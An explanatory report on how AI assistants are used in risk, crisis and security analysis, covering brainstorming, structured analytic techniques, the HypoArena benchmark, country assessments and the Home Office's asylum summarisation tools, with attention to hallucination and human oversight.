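# Using AI assistants in risk, crisis and security analysis: where they help and where human judgement must stay in charge

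## Who uses AI assistants in risk, crisis and security work, and for what?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot, Claude and Perplexity are products that use a large language model to answer questions, search or draft text on request. People in corporate and humanitarian security, policing, emergency management and government intelligence now use them to list what could go wrong, describe conditions in a country, judge how likely an event is and draft evacuation plans. Some of this use is official, but much of it is by individual staff using commercial products on which their employer has no policy.

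### The work

An imaginary security manager works for an aid organisation with sixty staff in two cities of a country that will hold a presidential election in three months. She starts by identifying threats, such as road accidents, robbery, detention at a checkpoint, riots after the count and a week-long mobile network outage. She then writes a country assessment, a written judgement of the political, security and practical risks in a country or region. For each threat, she estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do. She plans who travels in which vehicle, where people shelter if the airport closes and what would start an evacuation. Finally, she advises the country director, who makes the decisions.

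Nearly all of that is analysis, meaning work on what is happening and what may happen, rather than decisions about what to do. Two directors can accept the same estimate, say a one in ten chance that the airport closes in election week, and act differently because one runs a training course that can wait and the other runs a dialysis ward. Further study of the airport will not resolve that difference. Vinck and Pham draw much the same line in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*. They accept that AI can generate scenarios, summarise information and flag inconsistencies, but hold that questions such as whom to help first also involve values and responsibility.

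In practice, reporting events is hard to separate from advising on what to do. An assistant will return a fluent paragraph whether the manager asks what happened at the border this week or whether she should withdraw the field team. Even plain summarising has consequences, because when an assistant reduces forty incident reports to one paragraph, the director will never hear about most of the incidents.

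Long before language models, analysts disciplined their judgement with structured analytic techniques, which are set procedures that make an analyst's assumptions, evidence and alternatives visible. One of the best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, in which the analyst scores each piece of evidence against several rival explanations. Suppose army trucks appear in the capital. They might mean a coup, a routine rotation of troops or a rehearsal for a parade. The trucks fit all three explanations, so they favour none of them. A report that officers have sent their families abroad fits a coup far better than the other two. The analyst has to write this reasoning down, so a colleague can find any mistakes in it.

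### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers train a large language model on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the model calculates a probability for each possible next fragment (a word or part of a word). The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Further training makes the model more likely to produce answers that people find useful. Many current products also have the model generate lengthy working before the final answer, using the same procedure.

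Suppose the manager asks whether the road from her northern office to the airport is safe after dark. In the basic arrangement, the model answers without looking the road up. It draws on patterns in its training text, which ends before the product's release, and can produce a confident paragraph even if that text contained nothing about the road. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination.

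When an assistant uses search, the software sends queries to a search engine and copies text from the results into the model's input. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, in which the assistant first fetches documents and then answers from them. The documents could also be the organisation's own incident log and a year of embassy notices, rather than web pages. *How are humanitarian organisations using AI for research, information management*, a student project at the London School of Economics by Edwards, Cryan and Ali-Asghar-Lokhandwala, describes the method as a way to reduce hallucination. The model can still hallucinate, because it composes the sentences itself and can misstate a document in its input.

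The choice of documents matters too. Blice, Flott and colleagues (2025), in *An Inquiry into Artificial Intelligence (AI) as Related to Emergency Management*, contrast assistants that draw on the open web with systems confined to vetted collections. The open web offers breadth and recent news, along with a good deal that is false. A vetted collection is more dependable, but it goes out of date and has nothing to offer on a question outside its scope. (They call the two "open-source" and "closed-source", which is confusing, because in software those words normally describe whether the code is public.)

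In an agent, software lets the model run a search, open a file, change a spreadsheet or send a message, and then choose the next step based on the result. The manager could set one up to collect the overnight news, compare it with her incident log, update her table of threats and draft the morning bulletin to staff. "Human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve an output before anyone acts on it. The manager is in the loop if the bulletin waits for her approval, but not if the agent sends it to sixty phones before she reads it.

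### An early practitioner's account

Andrew Sheves, founder of the firm DCDR Risk, was among the first in the field to write about using AI assistants at work. In *Thinking about AI for risk, crisis and security*, written after about five months of using them, he estimated that he could build exercise materials (the invented scenarios and messages with which a crisis team rehearses) 50 to 100 times faster than before. In a later interview, GSX's *The AI Advantage* (2024), he said that processes that had taken two or three days by hand now took under ten minutes, "with very little difference in quality". He had expected an improvement of three to five times, but this is roughly 100 times or more, assuming eight-hour days.

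These are one man's estimates of his own work, and he builds such tools himself. He does not say how he timed the tasks or whether the ten minutes include checking. Exercise materials are also an especially easy test because they are fiction. A made-up bridge is harmless in an exercise, but if it appears in a country assessment, somebody may plan a route over it. The speed is believable for drafting, but it is a poor guide to how long a document takes when every statement in it has to be true.

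Sheves listed four limits: confidential data might leak into the models, they had no access to live data, they hallucinated, and users could easily lead them astray. He also sorted their output on a grid of precision and accuracy. He worried most about answers that were precise but inaccurate, because the detail made them look right.

AI assistants no longer lack live data. Sheves expected live access within 90 to 180 days, and by April 2025 Blice and colleagues could treat web search in ChatGPT and Perplexity as an ordinary feature. But search only finds what somebody has published, so it may miss a checkpoint that went up this morning.

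His other three limits still apply in some form. His remedy for the confidentiality problem was to give the model an anonymous company profile with only size, geography and industry. Some of the organisations that Edwards and colleagues interviewed between December 2025 and March 2026 were also careful about what they shared, using mostly public information and keeping sensitive data about the people they help out of external systems. Models also still hallucinate. ACCORD, the Austrian Red Cross department that compiles country information for asylum cases, uses a version of ChatGPT with extra training to write short summaries in English and German for its public database. Its staff check each summary and have found and corrected invented details.

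By 2024 Sheves was comparing the model to a junior associate who needs guidance, training and oversight, and insisting on keeping humans in the loop. People in the profession still use the comparison. It describes the supervision a model needs better than the errors it makes, because a junior who doesn't know the airport road will often say so, and a model is less likely to.

### How far use has spread

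The most often quoted figures come from the aid sector: about 70% of humanitarian workers use AI every week, and under 25% of organisations have a formal policy on it. Edwards and colleagues repeat them in that form. The "fewer than 25%" comes from an initial summary by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy, a training body, and the non-profit Data Friendly Space, published in July 2025. The full results followed in August in the Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence in 2025?* (2025). Of the 2,539 respondents in 144 countries and territories, 70% used AI tools daily or weekly, and 22% said their organisation had a formal policy.

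So the second figure is a share of respondents, not organisations. If many respondents work for the same few large agencies, the share of organisations with a policy could be quite different. The partners also recruited through their own networks, including users of the Academy's online courses, and they acknowledge that this probably attracted people more comfortable with technology than the wider workforce. They disclose that Data Friendly Space owns an AI platform for aid work.

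They repeated the exercise in January 2026, with results in the Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026).

| Share of respondents who | May–June 2025 (2,539 respondents) | January 2026 (1,729 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| have used AI tools for work | 93% | 95% |
| use them daily or weekly | 70% | 75% |
| report a formal AI policy at their organisation | 22% | 23% |
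| report AI as widely integrated there | 8% | 9% |
| think AI has improved efficiency | 47% | 65% |
| think AI has led to better decisions | 38% | 54% |
| use AI agents | not asked | 30% |

Respondents to both surveys were self-selected, so a change of a few points may mean nothing. The large rise in enthusiasm is harder to dismiss, but it is a change in opinion, and nobody measured the decisions themselves. The figure for agents may include some respondents who meant only chat products like ChatGPT. The survey defines agents as technology that takes actions on behalf of users, but the 2025 report had called those chat products "commercial AI agents".

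Local organisations have the least support and are the least likely to have an AI policy. In January 2026, 13% of their respondents reported having one, compared with 31% at international non-governmental organisations and 39% at UN agencies. Yet local organisations were the heaviest daily users of AI. Daily use was 60% in Sudan. Our imaginary manager's colleagues in the field are very likely using an assistant already, whether or not head office has a policy.

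They use AI mostly for language work: writing and editing, research and planning, pulling information together, and translation. Fewer than one in ten use it for technical tasks such as forecasting or satellite imagery. At CARE International UK, according to Edwards and colleagues, staff use Copilot and ChatGPT to draft emails, check data in spreadsheets and review project reports. Such work is often clerical, but it becomes analysis when it influences which information an organisation keeps and highlights. Vinck and Pham, who co-founded the data-collection platform KoboToolbox and are now adding AI to it, warn that tools that translate, transcribe and sort people's answers have this effect.

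Data on corporate security is more limited. In late 2024, ASIS International, the professional association for security managers, surveyed mainly its own members and customers, and about 445 security professionals answered the questions on AI. *Corporate Security Is Curious about AI, But Is It Useful Yet?* (2025) reports that 57% of them had used at least one of eight kinds of AI tool. These ranged from drafting messages with ChatGPT to facial recognition at the door, so the share who had used an AI assistant could be much lower. Among those who had used at least one tool, 46% called it helpful, 9% said it far exceeded their expectations, 21% saw marginal effects and one in five thought it too soon to tell. Jean-Fernand Perenne, who directs risk and security at the retail technology company VusionGroup, wanted help assessing threats to supply chains, reputation and executives, but had not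 yet found a tool that he thought would do it.

That was two years ago, which is a long time with this technology. The survey *Beyond the Chatbot* (2026) states that no systematic data exists on how widely or deeply analysts who write risk assessments inside companies have adopted AI, and it sets out to collect some. The nearest recent figures are for cybersecurity, a related field with different tools. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks*, a 2026 survey by the training company SANS Institute found that active use of AI had risen from 50% to 78% in a year. Two-thirds of practitioners said that AI guidance had misled them at least once. Corporate security teams may well have adopted AI as quickly, though nobody has yet shown that they have.

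### The CIA's announced use

In a speech on 9 April 2026, CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, as reported in Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). The projects included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

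In Defense One's account of the machine-written report, Ellis says only that the agency used AI to generate it. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the stronger claim that no humans were involved in writing it. The difference matters because a report drafted by software and then checked by an analyst is a faster version of ordinary work, while one that went to readers unchecked would be something new. Defense One does not give the report's subject or its readers, so the episode shows that the agency is willing to try this, but not how good the result was.

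The CIA plans to build AI "coworkers" into its analysis platforms to sort incoming material, flag trends, edit drafts for clarity and check them against its tradecraft standards. Semafor reports a two-year timetable. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of agents within a decade. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, has since argued that it cannot wait for a risk-free approach (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*).

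Ellis also said that people would keep making the important decisions and that the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Yet the same list of tasks includes helping to draft key judgments. These are the short conclusions at the start of an intelligence assessment, the part busy readers are most likely to read. An analyst who starts from a machine's draft of them sees its conclusions before forming their own.

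## Do AI assistants help analysts think of risks and scenarios?

AI assistants help people come up with more ideas, and often better ones. But the ideas tend to resemble each other, which is a bigger problem for a list of risks than for most other lists.

### Why brainstorming suits an assistant

If the security manager asks an AI assistant for fifty things that could go wrong in election week and thirty are silly, she can cross those out after a few seconds' reading each. A mistake in a route plan is more serious because it could put a car on the wrong road. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about new products. An idea's value can't fall below zero, because people can throw the idea away. A product designer also needs only one excellent idea, so it helps to generate many widely varied ideas and pick the best.

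A designer needs only one excellent idea for a lamp, but in a risk list, an excellent paragraph on carjacking does not make up for leaving out the dam upstream. *From Laboratories to Language Models*, an opinion article in Georgetown University's security studies journal, GSSR, repeats the economist Thomas Schelling's remark that nobody, however able, can list the ideas they would never have had, and suggests that language models could supply some of them. That is plausible, since a model's training text covers far more places and trades than one person's career. But the manager can only cross out risks that are on the list, and a long, tidy list makes it harder to notice that something is missing.

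### Asking questions and checking assumptions

In May 2025, Scott Roberts, who teaches cybersecurity at Utah State University, presented three small applications he had built, each of which runs a structured technique with a language model. Roberts (2025) writes in *LLM SATs FTW* that he built them because people find these techniques difficult to learn, apply and teach, and need a group and a lot of time to do them properly. An analyst working alone often skips them.

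The simplest technique is starbursting, in which analysts write questions about a topic, grouped under who, what, when, where, why and how, before they try to answer any. Roberts's application sends the topic to the model with a single instruction, and the model returns the questions. He tried it on a ransomware attack on a hospital, in which criminals lock the hospital's files and demand payment. The questions included who carried out the attack, when the hospital discovered it and why it succeeded. These are sensible questions, but they would apply almost as well to an attack on another kind of organisation. None of the questions under who, what, when, where and why mentions a patient, an ambulance or an operating theatre.

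An AI assistant given a one-line topic tends to produce general questions. The manager would get more useful ones by describing her sixty staff, two cities and one airport, and asking for questions that apply only to her office. "Whose passport is at an embassy for a visa?" is a good question because somebody can find out the answer within a few hours.

The assistant can also ask the staff questions. In the experiments reported in *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people whose assistant asked them questions produced more varied ideas than people whose assistant took the lead and answered in one go. Their ideas were also more varied after the exchange than before. But they had less guidance, and so less help improving the quality of their ideas.

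Once there is a draft, the analyst does a key assumptions check by listing what must be true for the conclusion to hold and asking how well supported each item is. If the manager's draft says that all staff can leave within 24 hours, it probably assumes that the airport stays open and that the drivers will come to work on election night.

Roberts's application extracts the text of a finished report and has the model list its assumptions. He tested it on a Strider Technologies report about North Korean IT workers who take jobs abroad. A published summary of his companion post, also called *LLM SATs FTW*, says that the model produced 30 assumptions of "varying quality". Some of those on his slides look more like findings, for example that the workers use false identities. The report was too long for GPT-4, so Roberts had to split it, and the model often missed evidence in another part. Many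 current models can take a whole report at once, which should reduce that error, but the manager still has to ask the drivers whether they will come to work.

### Competing explanations for a fuel shortage

Roberts's third application runs an analysis of competing hypotheses in stages. The model first lists possible answers to a question. In separate requests, it then produces evidence for and against each answer, and in further requests it scores each piece of evidence from −5 (strongly against) to +5 (strongly for). The software adds up the scores and exports a spreadsheet, in which the analyst can change scores and add evidence before deciding. Roberts tried it on the question of who planted the XZ backdoor, a hidden way into computers, in a widely used piece of free software.

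This differs from the textbook method in two ways. First, analysts normally start from reports they have collected, but here the model writes the evidence itself, so an invented fact can enter the table and be scored. Second, analysts using the textbook method reject explanations that the evidence contradicts. Adding up scores instead allows a lot of weak supporting evidence to outweigh a fact that should have ruled an explanation out.

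In an invented example, fuel suddenly runs short near the manager's northern office a week before the government raises petrol and diesel prices. She thinks of three explanations and has four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Tankers are late | Traders are hoarding before the price rise | The army is taking fuel for an operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every filling station has a long queue | fits | fits | fits |
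| The depot's log shows tankers arriving on schedule | counts against | fits | fits |
| Diesel has run out, but petrol is still on sale | fits | counts against | fits |
| A social media post says soldiers are filling drums at the depot | neutral | neutral | fits |

The queues fit every explanation, as do the army trucks in the capital, so she could delete the row for the queues without changing the result, even though everyone in the office is talking about them. The depot log counts against the explanation that tankers were late. The diesel evidence counts against hoarding, because traders who expected both petrol and diesel prices to rise should have bought up petrol too. The army explanation is the only one with no evidence against it.

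If a model had filled in this table, the manager would need to check the diesel row first. That row depends on the price rise covering both fuels, which the table doesn't state. If the rise covered only diesel, the same observation would support hoarding. A model that lacks the government's announcement may guess which fuels are covered, and its table will look just as tidy as one based on the announcement.

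The social media post needs checking too. It contradicts nothing, so it cannot eliminate any explanation in the textbook method, but it can badly distort a running total. If three websites repeat the post and the model scores each copy at +4, one unverified rumour adds 12 points to the army explanation, enough to cancel two of the strongest possible contradictions.

The worst problem is a missing column, meaning an explanation that nobody wrote down. Suppose the electricity grid failed on Monday and every shop in town is now running a diesel generator. That explains the queues, the punctual tankers and the missing diesel, and it is much less alarming than a military operation, but careful scoring would not have found it. An assistant is probably most useful before the scoring starts, when the manager can ask it for ten more explanations. She should ask neutrally, because if she asks why the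 army is taking the fuel, the assistant may accept that premise. Even a good table only ranks the explanations, and putting a probability on each is a separate task.

### A large test of models and techniques

Roberts's examples are single cases, whereas HypoArena, a benchmark released in July 2026, has 988 cases. Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Before the Action* how they built these from finished expert documents, including research papers, analyses of company accounts, engineers' reports on computer failures and official US investigations of transport and chemical accidents. GPT-5.4 rewrote each document to keep the facts and remove the conclusions, and a second step checked for leaked conclusions. Specialists reviewed 60 of the rewritten documents and passed 92% of them.

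Fifteen models then proposed explanations worth investigating, each with supporting evidence or a plan for testing it. They gave one explanation per case in the three scientific fields and could give any number in the other three.

Since a case can have several good answers, the researchers compared answers with each other instead of marking them against an answer key. A judging model, Seed 2.0 Pro, compared two anonymous answers to the same case and decided which was better and by how much, then did so again with the order reversed. Its criteria included whether the explanations were based on the facts, went beyond the obvious and were well supported. When the model being tested could give several explanations, their breadth, distinctness and usefulness also counted. Software converted the verdicts into ratings like those used for chess players.

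Human experts judged 1,500 comparisons in three of the fields, and their overall ranking of the models was almost the same as the judging model's. Individual verdicts are less reliable, since a second judging model agreed with the first only about two-thirds of the time. The experts did not judge any of the accident cases, which are the closest to security work.

The hypotheses from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked highest, above even those that GPT-5.4 had extracted from the experts' own documents. That is impressive, but it does not show that the models would outperform investigators at work, because an extract from a finished report leaves out much of what its writers considered.

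The researchers also let each model choose from 12 structured analytic skills, which were written instructions for techniques such as starbursting, an assumptions check, analysis of competing hypotheses and the premortem. In a premortem, the analyst assumes that the favoured explanation is wrong and works out how the mistake happened. On average across the six fields, the skills raised the ratings of nine models and lowered those of six. Most gains were under 10 points, but Kimi K2.5, the weakest model without the skills, gained 88. Claude Opus 4.6 lost nearly 60. A count of the published ratings by field is more informative than these averages.

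| Field | Cases | Models that did better with the skills (of 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical science | 244 | 2 |
| Machine learning | 218 | 5 |
| Social science | 163 | 4 |
| Financial analysis | 114 | 11 |
| IT operations | 146 | 10 |
| Safety investigation | 103 | 12 |

The skills mostly helped when a model could submit several explanations and mostly hurt when it could submit only one, probably because many of these techniques are meant to widen the range of possibilities. The most encouraging result in the benchmark for a security team was in safety investigation, where the average gain was about 38 points. For comparison, the best and worst models were about 435 points apart without the skills.

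This still doesn't show that the skills help people foresee risks. The accidents had already happened, and the judge assessed how well the models argued, not whether they were right. The judge's instructions also favoured a few well-grounded explanations over many loose ones. That suits a shortlist, but it gives little credit to the far-fetched possibilities that a risk brainstorm is meant to catch.

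Zhong and colleagues also found that, in several of the logs they inspected, a model using the skills had worked out many explanations but left most of them out of its final answer. Analysts can address this by asking for the full working list as well as the shortlist.

More elaborate arrangements do not necessarily do better. Robin Dimyanoglu, who writes the Predictive Defense blog, spent a weekend building a team of AI agents. One interviewed the customer, one chose sources and gave them trust scores, and one collected material word for word without seeing the question, so that it could not look for a favoured answer. Other agents generated scenarios, tried to refute them and checked assumptions, and the last wrote the report. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?*, Dimyanoglu (2026) concludes "Apparently Not". One weekend project is weak evidence of what a better-funded team could build,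 but it does show that dividing the work into the right roles is not enough.

A team also cannot assume that the techniques work well when people use them. GSSR argues that red-teaming, in which colleagues attack a plan or argument, and similar methods often fail to prevent errors, especially when the people using them are biased. It reports no experiment to support this. It also proposes testing structured techniques by checking whether they improve models' predictions. HypoArena comes close to that, but it measures the quality of explanations, not the accuracy of predictions.

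### Better ideas that are more alike

*Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pools 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI did somewhat better on creative tasks than people working without it (by 0.27 standard deviations), but their ideas were much less diverse (by 0.86).

Terwiesch and colleagues show both effects in one comparison. They took 200 product ideas that business students had produced in 2021, before ChatGPT, and had GPT-4 generate another 200. Young Americans then rated how likely they were to buy each product. Of the 40 best-rated ideas, 35 came from the model. But the model's ideas were more alike, scoring 0.41 to 0.43 on a measure of text similarity, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. The students' more unusual ideas tended to be less popular. A product designer can accept missing such ideas, but an unusual risk may be the one a manager needs to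 list.

The researchers also tried ways to restore variety, with some surprising results. Asking the model to make its ideas bolder backfired, because many of them ended up involving scents. Requesting each idea in a fresh session made them more alike still. Three other approaches worked well:

- mixing ideas from four companies' models, which brought variety up to about the students' level
- giving the model randomly chosen characters to write for, such as a nursing student on night shifts
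- having people choose the problem and the model propose solutions

Generating more ideas also helped. As the pool grew from 100 ideas to 1,000, it came closer to covering the students' ideas, but some student ideas were still far from anything the model produced. The models in these tests date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Similarity between AI answers matters most when several organisations compare their risk lists. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which AI improved individual stories but made them more similar as a group. If five aid agencies in a city ask the same assistant for election risks, their lists may agree because they share a source. That agreement will look like confirmation, even though all five may have missed the same risk, such as a dam failure.

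The timing of access also matters. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 148 three-person teams to different schedules of access to the same model during a product-design task. Some teams had it for 15 minutes while gathering ideas, and others for 15 minutes afterwards, when they were meant to choose and develop the best ones. Experts rated the early group's work 0.62 standard deviations higher.

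Teams with early access to AI had about 20 ideas when it was time to choose, compared with about 4 for teams without AI, and narrowed theirs to fewer than three. Teams that got access late looked for new ideas when they should have been choosing. They submitted 73% more proposals than teams without AI, but the proposals were no more creative. Some of the model's text went into the submissions without appearing in the team's chat. In a security team, a risk would enter the plan this way without any discussion.

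Consulting an assistant too early may narrow people's ideas. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which writers who consulted a model before thinking for themselves converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. Together, these results suggest an order of work in which each person writes a list alone, the assistant adds to it, and the group then compares everything and cuts.

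In the study closest to security work, *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026), 54 people in ten workshops brainstormed the possible harms and benefits of two AI products. AI help improved the results for a companion chatbot but made little difference for a system that allocates donated kidneys, which takes specialist knowledge to assess. Assessing a checkpoint in a particular district is probably more like assessing the kidney system, since the people who understand the checkpoint have seldom written about it. Participants used the AI less while coming up with ideas than later, when grouping them and working out remedies.

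### Designing crisis exercises

A crisis exercise needs a scenario, a timetable of messages that escalate the situation, and a list of the decisions the team should have to make after each one. An assistant can draft all of these quickly, as Sheves found, but a vivid exercise can still fail to test the team's plan. For example, if the plan depends on mobile phones and they work throughout the scenario, the team won't find out that its satellite phone has no credit.

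Starting from a weak point in the plan is therefore better than asking for "a realistic crisis". The manager might choose the plan's reliance on one fuel supplier and ask for ten ways the supply could fail during an evacuation. This arrangement, in which a person chooses the problem and the model supplies the variety, worked for Terwiesch and colleagues. She could also adapt their random constraints by writing conditions on slips of paper, such as a public holiday, a director on leave or a flooded road, and drawing two before each exercise. Otherwise the fourth exercise may look a lot like the first, and staff will mainly get better at handling the kind of crisis the assistant produces most often.

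The Futures Wheel, one of the methods Govers and colleagues used in their workshops, would also suit the timetable of messages. People put an event in the middle of a page and ask what would happen next, then ask the same about each answer, working outwards in three rings. For example, if the mobile network fails, staff cannot report in. The office then cannot tell who is missing, and the director has to decide whether to send a car to look for them. An assistant can suggest further branches, but someone who knows the office should check each step, because a team that rehearses with an invented radio mast may look for it in a real emergency.

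## Can AI assistants write a reliable country assessment?

An AI assistant can write a usable draft of a country assessment from documents that someone has chosen and checked. It is less reliable when it has to find the sources itself, and it cannot supply information that nobody has published. That information may matter most to a manager preparing for an election.

Writing a country assessment involves collecting, translating and summarising sources, weighing them against each other, describing the situation and judging what it means for a particular organisation. Much of the evidence on how assistants handle this work comes from asylum cases. Governments and specialist organisations research conditions in the countries that asylum seekers have left and compile the results as country-of-origin information. Officials use it to decide whether a person would be in danger after returning.

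These researchers work to demanding standards, because a mistake can send someone back to a country where they face prison or worse. *Unlocking Artificial Intelligence's Potential in COI Research* (Kanoulas, 2025), a paper for the UN refugee agency, lists them as relevance, reliability, objectivity, accuracy, currency, traceability to a source and transparency about method. Security managers want the same qualities in their assessments, although lawyers seldom search those for errors.

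### Finding sources

Robert Dover, a professor at the University of Hull, writes for Centrum Balticum that publicly available AI models are good at pulling together public information. He doubts that they will save intelligence agencies labour in the short to medium term, because somebody has to record and test where each piece came from.

ACCORD and ten government units that research countries of origin are working out common rules for AI. Some units use ChatGPT, some allow only Microsoft Copilot and some ban AI tools altogether. ACCORD's *Assessment of Needs and Requirements* (2026) distinguishes using AI to find information from using it to process information researchers already have. It assumes that processing is easier to check, because a researcher can compare the output with the original document, whereas after an open search she first has to establish where a statement came from.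 But an open search may turn up information she would otherwise have missed.

ACCORD's own staff have become more cautious about AI with experience. Their September 2025 blog post, *Up and down (and up?) the AI hype cycle*, recounts that summarising and paraphrasing worked well in early trials, but two years later the colleagues who had first promoted ChatGPT sometimes felt like the sceptics. They worried about invented facts, the growing amount of machine-written text on the web and search engines that answer a question without sending the user to a source. They point out that sources matter far more in an asylum case than for a pancake recipe.

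The manager's drivers may know that a new police unit took over the bridge last week, and her landlord may know which families have left town, but the assistant can't find either fact by searching unless somebody publishes it. As with the list of risks, she should ask her drivers and landlord before she reads the assistant's draft.

### Translating local reports

An assistant may help most with translation. A manager who cannot read the main local language can use it to follow newspapers in that language, and transcription can do the same for local radio. The units in ACCORD's project want both, but they warn that translation errors can distort a source's meaning. They propose clearly labelling machine-translated material and letting researchers exclude it from their results.

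Some translation errors are hard to spot because the text reads well. The French word *interpellé*, common in police news, can mean that officers stopped a man for questioning or that they arrested him. An assistant may choose "arrested" without mentioning the other possibility. If it does this with five reports from the same week, the assessment could describe a wave of arrests when officers had only stopped people for questioning.

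The people Edwards and colleagues interviewed had similar concerns. ACCORD and CARE International UK both said that machine translations need human review, especially in languages where the output follows English phrasing. An employee of UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees, said that Palestinian documents have no standard format, which makes it harder for AI models to extract the key information from some of them.

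An assistant that works well in French may work poorly in Tigrinya, because models learn from text and some languages have far less of it online. Before relying on an assistant for a little-covered language, the manager could ask a bilingual colleague to translate ten recent local reports and compare the results with the assistant's translations. This would take an afternoon and test the assistant on the language and subject she needs.

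### Summarising documents at ACCORD

ACCORD's staff corrected invented details in model-drafted summaries for its public database, ecoi.net. Edwards and colleagues describe these details as plausible but give no examples or count, so the error rate could be one in ten or one in a thousand.

Their report also rests on limited evidence. Three master's students wrote it, using published policies and interviews with seven people, in addition to an initial interview with ACCORD. They acknowledge that the sample is not representative.

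The students recommend that ACCORD build a retrieval system on its own servers. An embedding model would turn each document and each researcher's question into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and the system would fetch the documents whose numbers are closest to the question's. A search for "at risk groups" would also find material on "vulnerable groups". An open model such as Llama or Mistral, also running on ACCORD's servers, would write an answer from the retrieved documents. A smaller model could label routine documents by topic.

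This design keeps confidential material away from outside companies, but most of the material on ecoi.net is public, and the students accept outside models for public material. The design also may not prevent the errors that ACCORD found, because a model that summarises a document normally has that document in its input already.

Retrieval can also introduce errors. Retrieval systems often split long documents into passages before searching them, which Hallmann, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Country of Origin Information Research with AI*, call chunking. If one passage says that the northern road is open and the next says that it closes at dusk, the software may fetch only the first. The assistant's answer would then be dangerous even though it matched its source. Hallmann and colleagues also describe how models tend to give less attention to the middle of a long input than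 to its beginning and end, so a vital exception halfway through a report may be left out of the summary.

### The Home Office's two asylum tools

The UK Home Office has published figures on two similar tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses asylum interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Asylum Policy Search answers caseworkers' questions from the department's own country notes, so it is closer to what a security manager would use. The department's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers pilots of both between May and December 2024, which compared caseworkers who used a tool with caseworkers who did not.

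| | Case summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Text that the tool condenses | interview transcripts | country policy notes |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without it | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Summaries that specialists rejected | 9% | not reported |
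| Surveyed users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

Reviewing a transcript took 32% less time with the summary, about 49 minutes instead of 72. Policy search saved about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. But caseworkers logged the data themselves, and the department chose offices by availability rather than to represent the whole service.

The department also checked a sample of decisions and found similar quality with and without the tools. This finding is less reassuring for the interview summaries, because technical specialists had read every summary before the caseworkers did and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore did not show how unscreened summaries would affect decisions.

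The only evidence on the accuracy of policy search is users' opinions. In the survey, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately, and 5% were not. But a caseworker would have to read the original note to know whether an answer had left out an important paragraph.

Some caseworkers said the interview summaries saved them little time because nothing showed where in the transcript each statement came from. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot simple. A security team should include them, since a page number beside each claim lets readers check it without a long search.

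Policy search became available to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, and the case summaries became operational on 27 April 2026. A week before the summaries launched, the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) answered a question about error rates by citing the pilot's 9% figure in *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament.

Later sample checks found a higher error rate than the pilot, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), which draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. The group, which campaigns against the tools, also says that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July. Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked, or 22%, failed.

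If the department picked those summaries at random, the difference between 9% and 22% is unlikely to be due to chance. Stricter marking could explain it, but the department has not published the marking form. Open Rights Group says that both tools use GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the best current models might do better. But a government department can still rely on a two-year-old model for very serious work.

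The two sides also disagree about the safeguards. In a second answer, in *Asylum*, Norris (2026) said that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that nobody requires caseworkers to compare the generated text with the original, and that the text shapes what they see before they decide. Both accounts could be accurate, because a caseworker may read the whole transcript but only after reading a summary that influences which parts seem important.

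Asylum applicants could spot errors that a caseworker would miss, but the Home Office does not show them the summaries. Open Rights Group commissioned a legal opinion, which concluded that failing to tell applicants about the tools is probably unlawful (*Home Office use of AI in asylum cases likely to be unlawful*). Outsiders also have limited means of checking the tools. The UK's information regulator ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026) that the Home Office could withhold information it held about the pilot evaluation.

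An independent inspection may follow. The borders inspectorate, which had already described one tool's effectiveness and reliability as "varied", has asked the campaigners for more information, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The Home Office replied that trained caseworkers make the decisions and that it would publish updated evaluations.

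### Weighing sources

Caseworkers who use policy search have an advantage over the security manager because specialists have already chosen the sources. The Home Office's *Purpose, methodology and use* explains that its country team selects material following European guidelines and ACCORD's training manual. An assistant that searches the open web has no such team to select its sources.

An AI assistant can still help with the comparison. Kanoulas suggests using models to flag contradictions between documents, outdated references and emotional or one-sided language. If two newspapers give different dates for the same attack, an assistant can find the conflict in seconds, and the manager can then call someone who was there.

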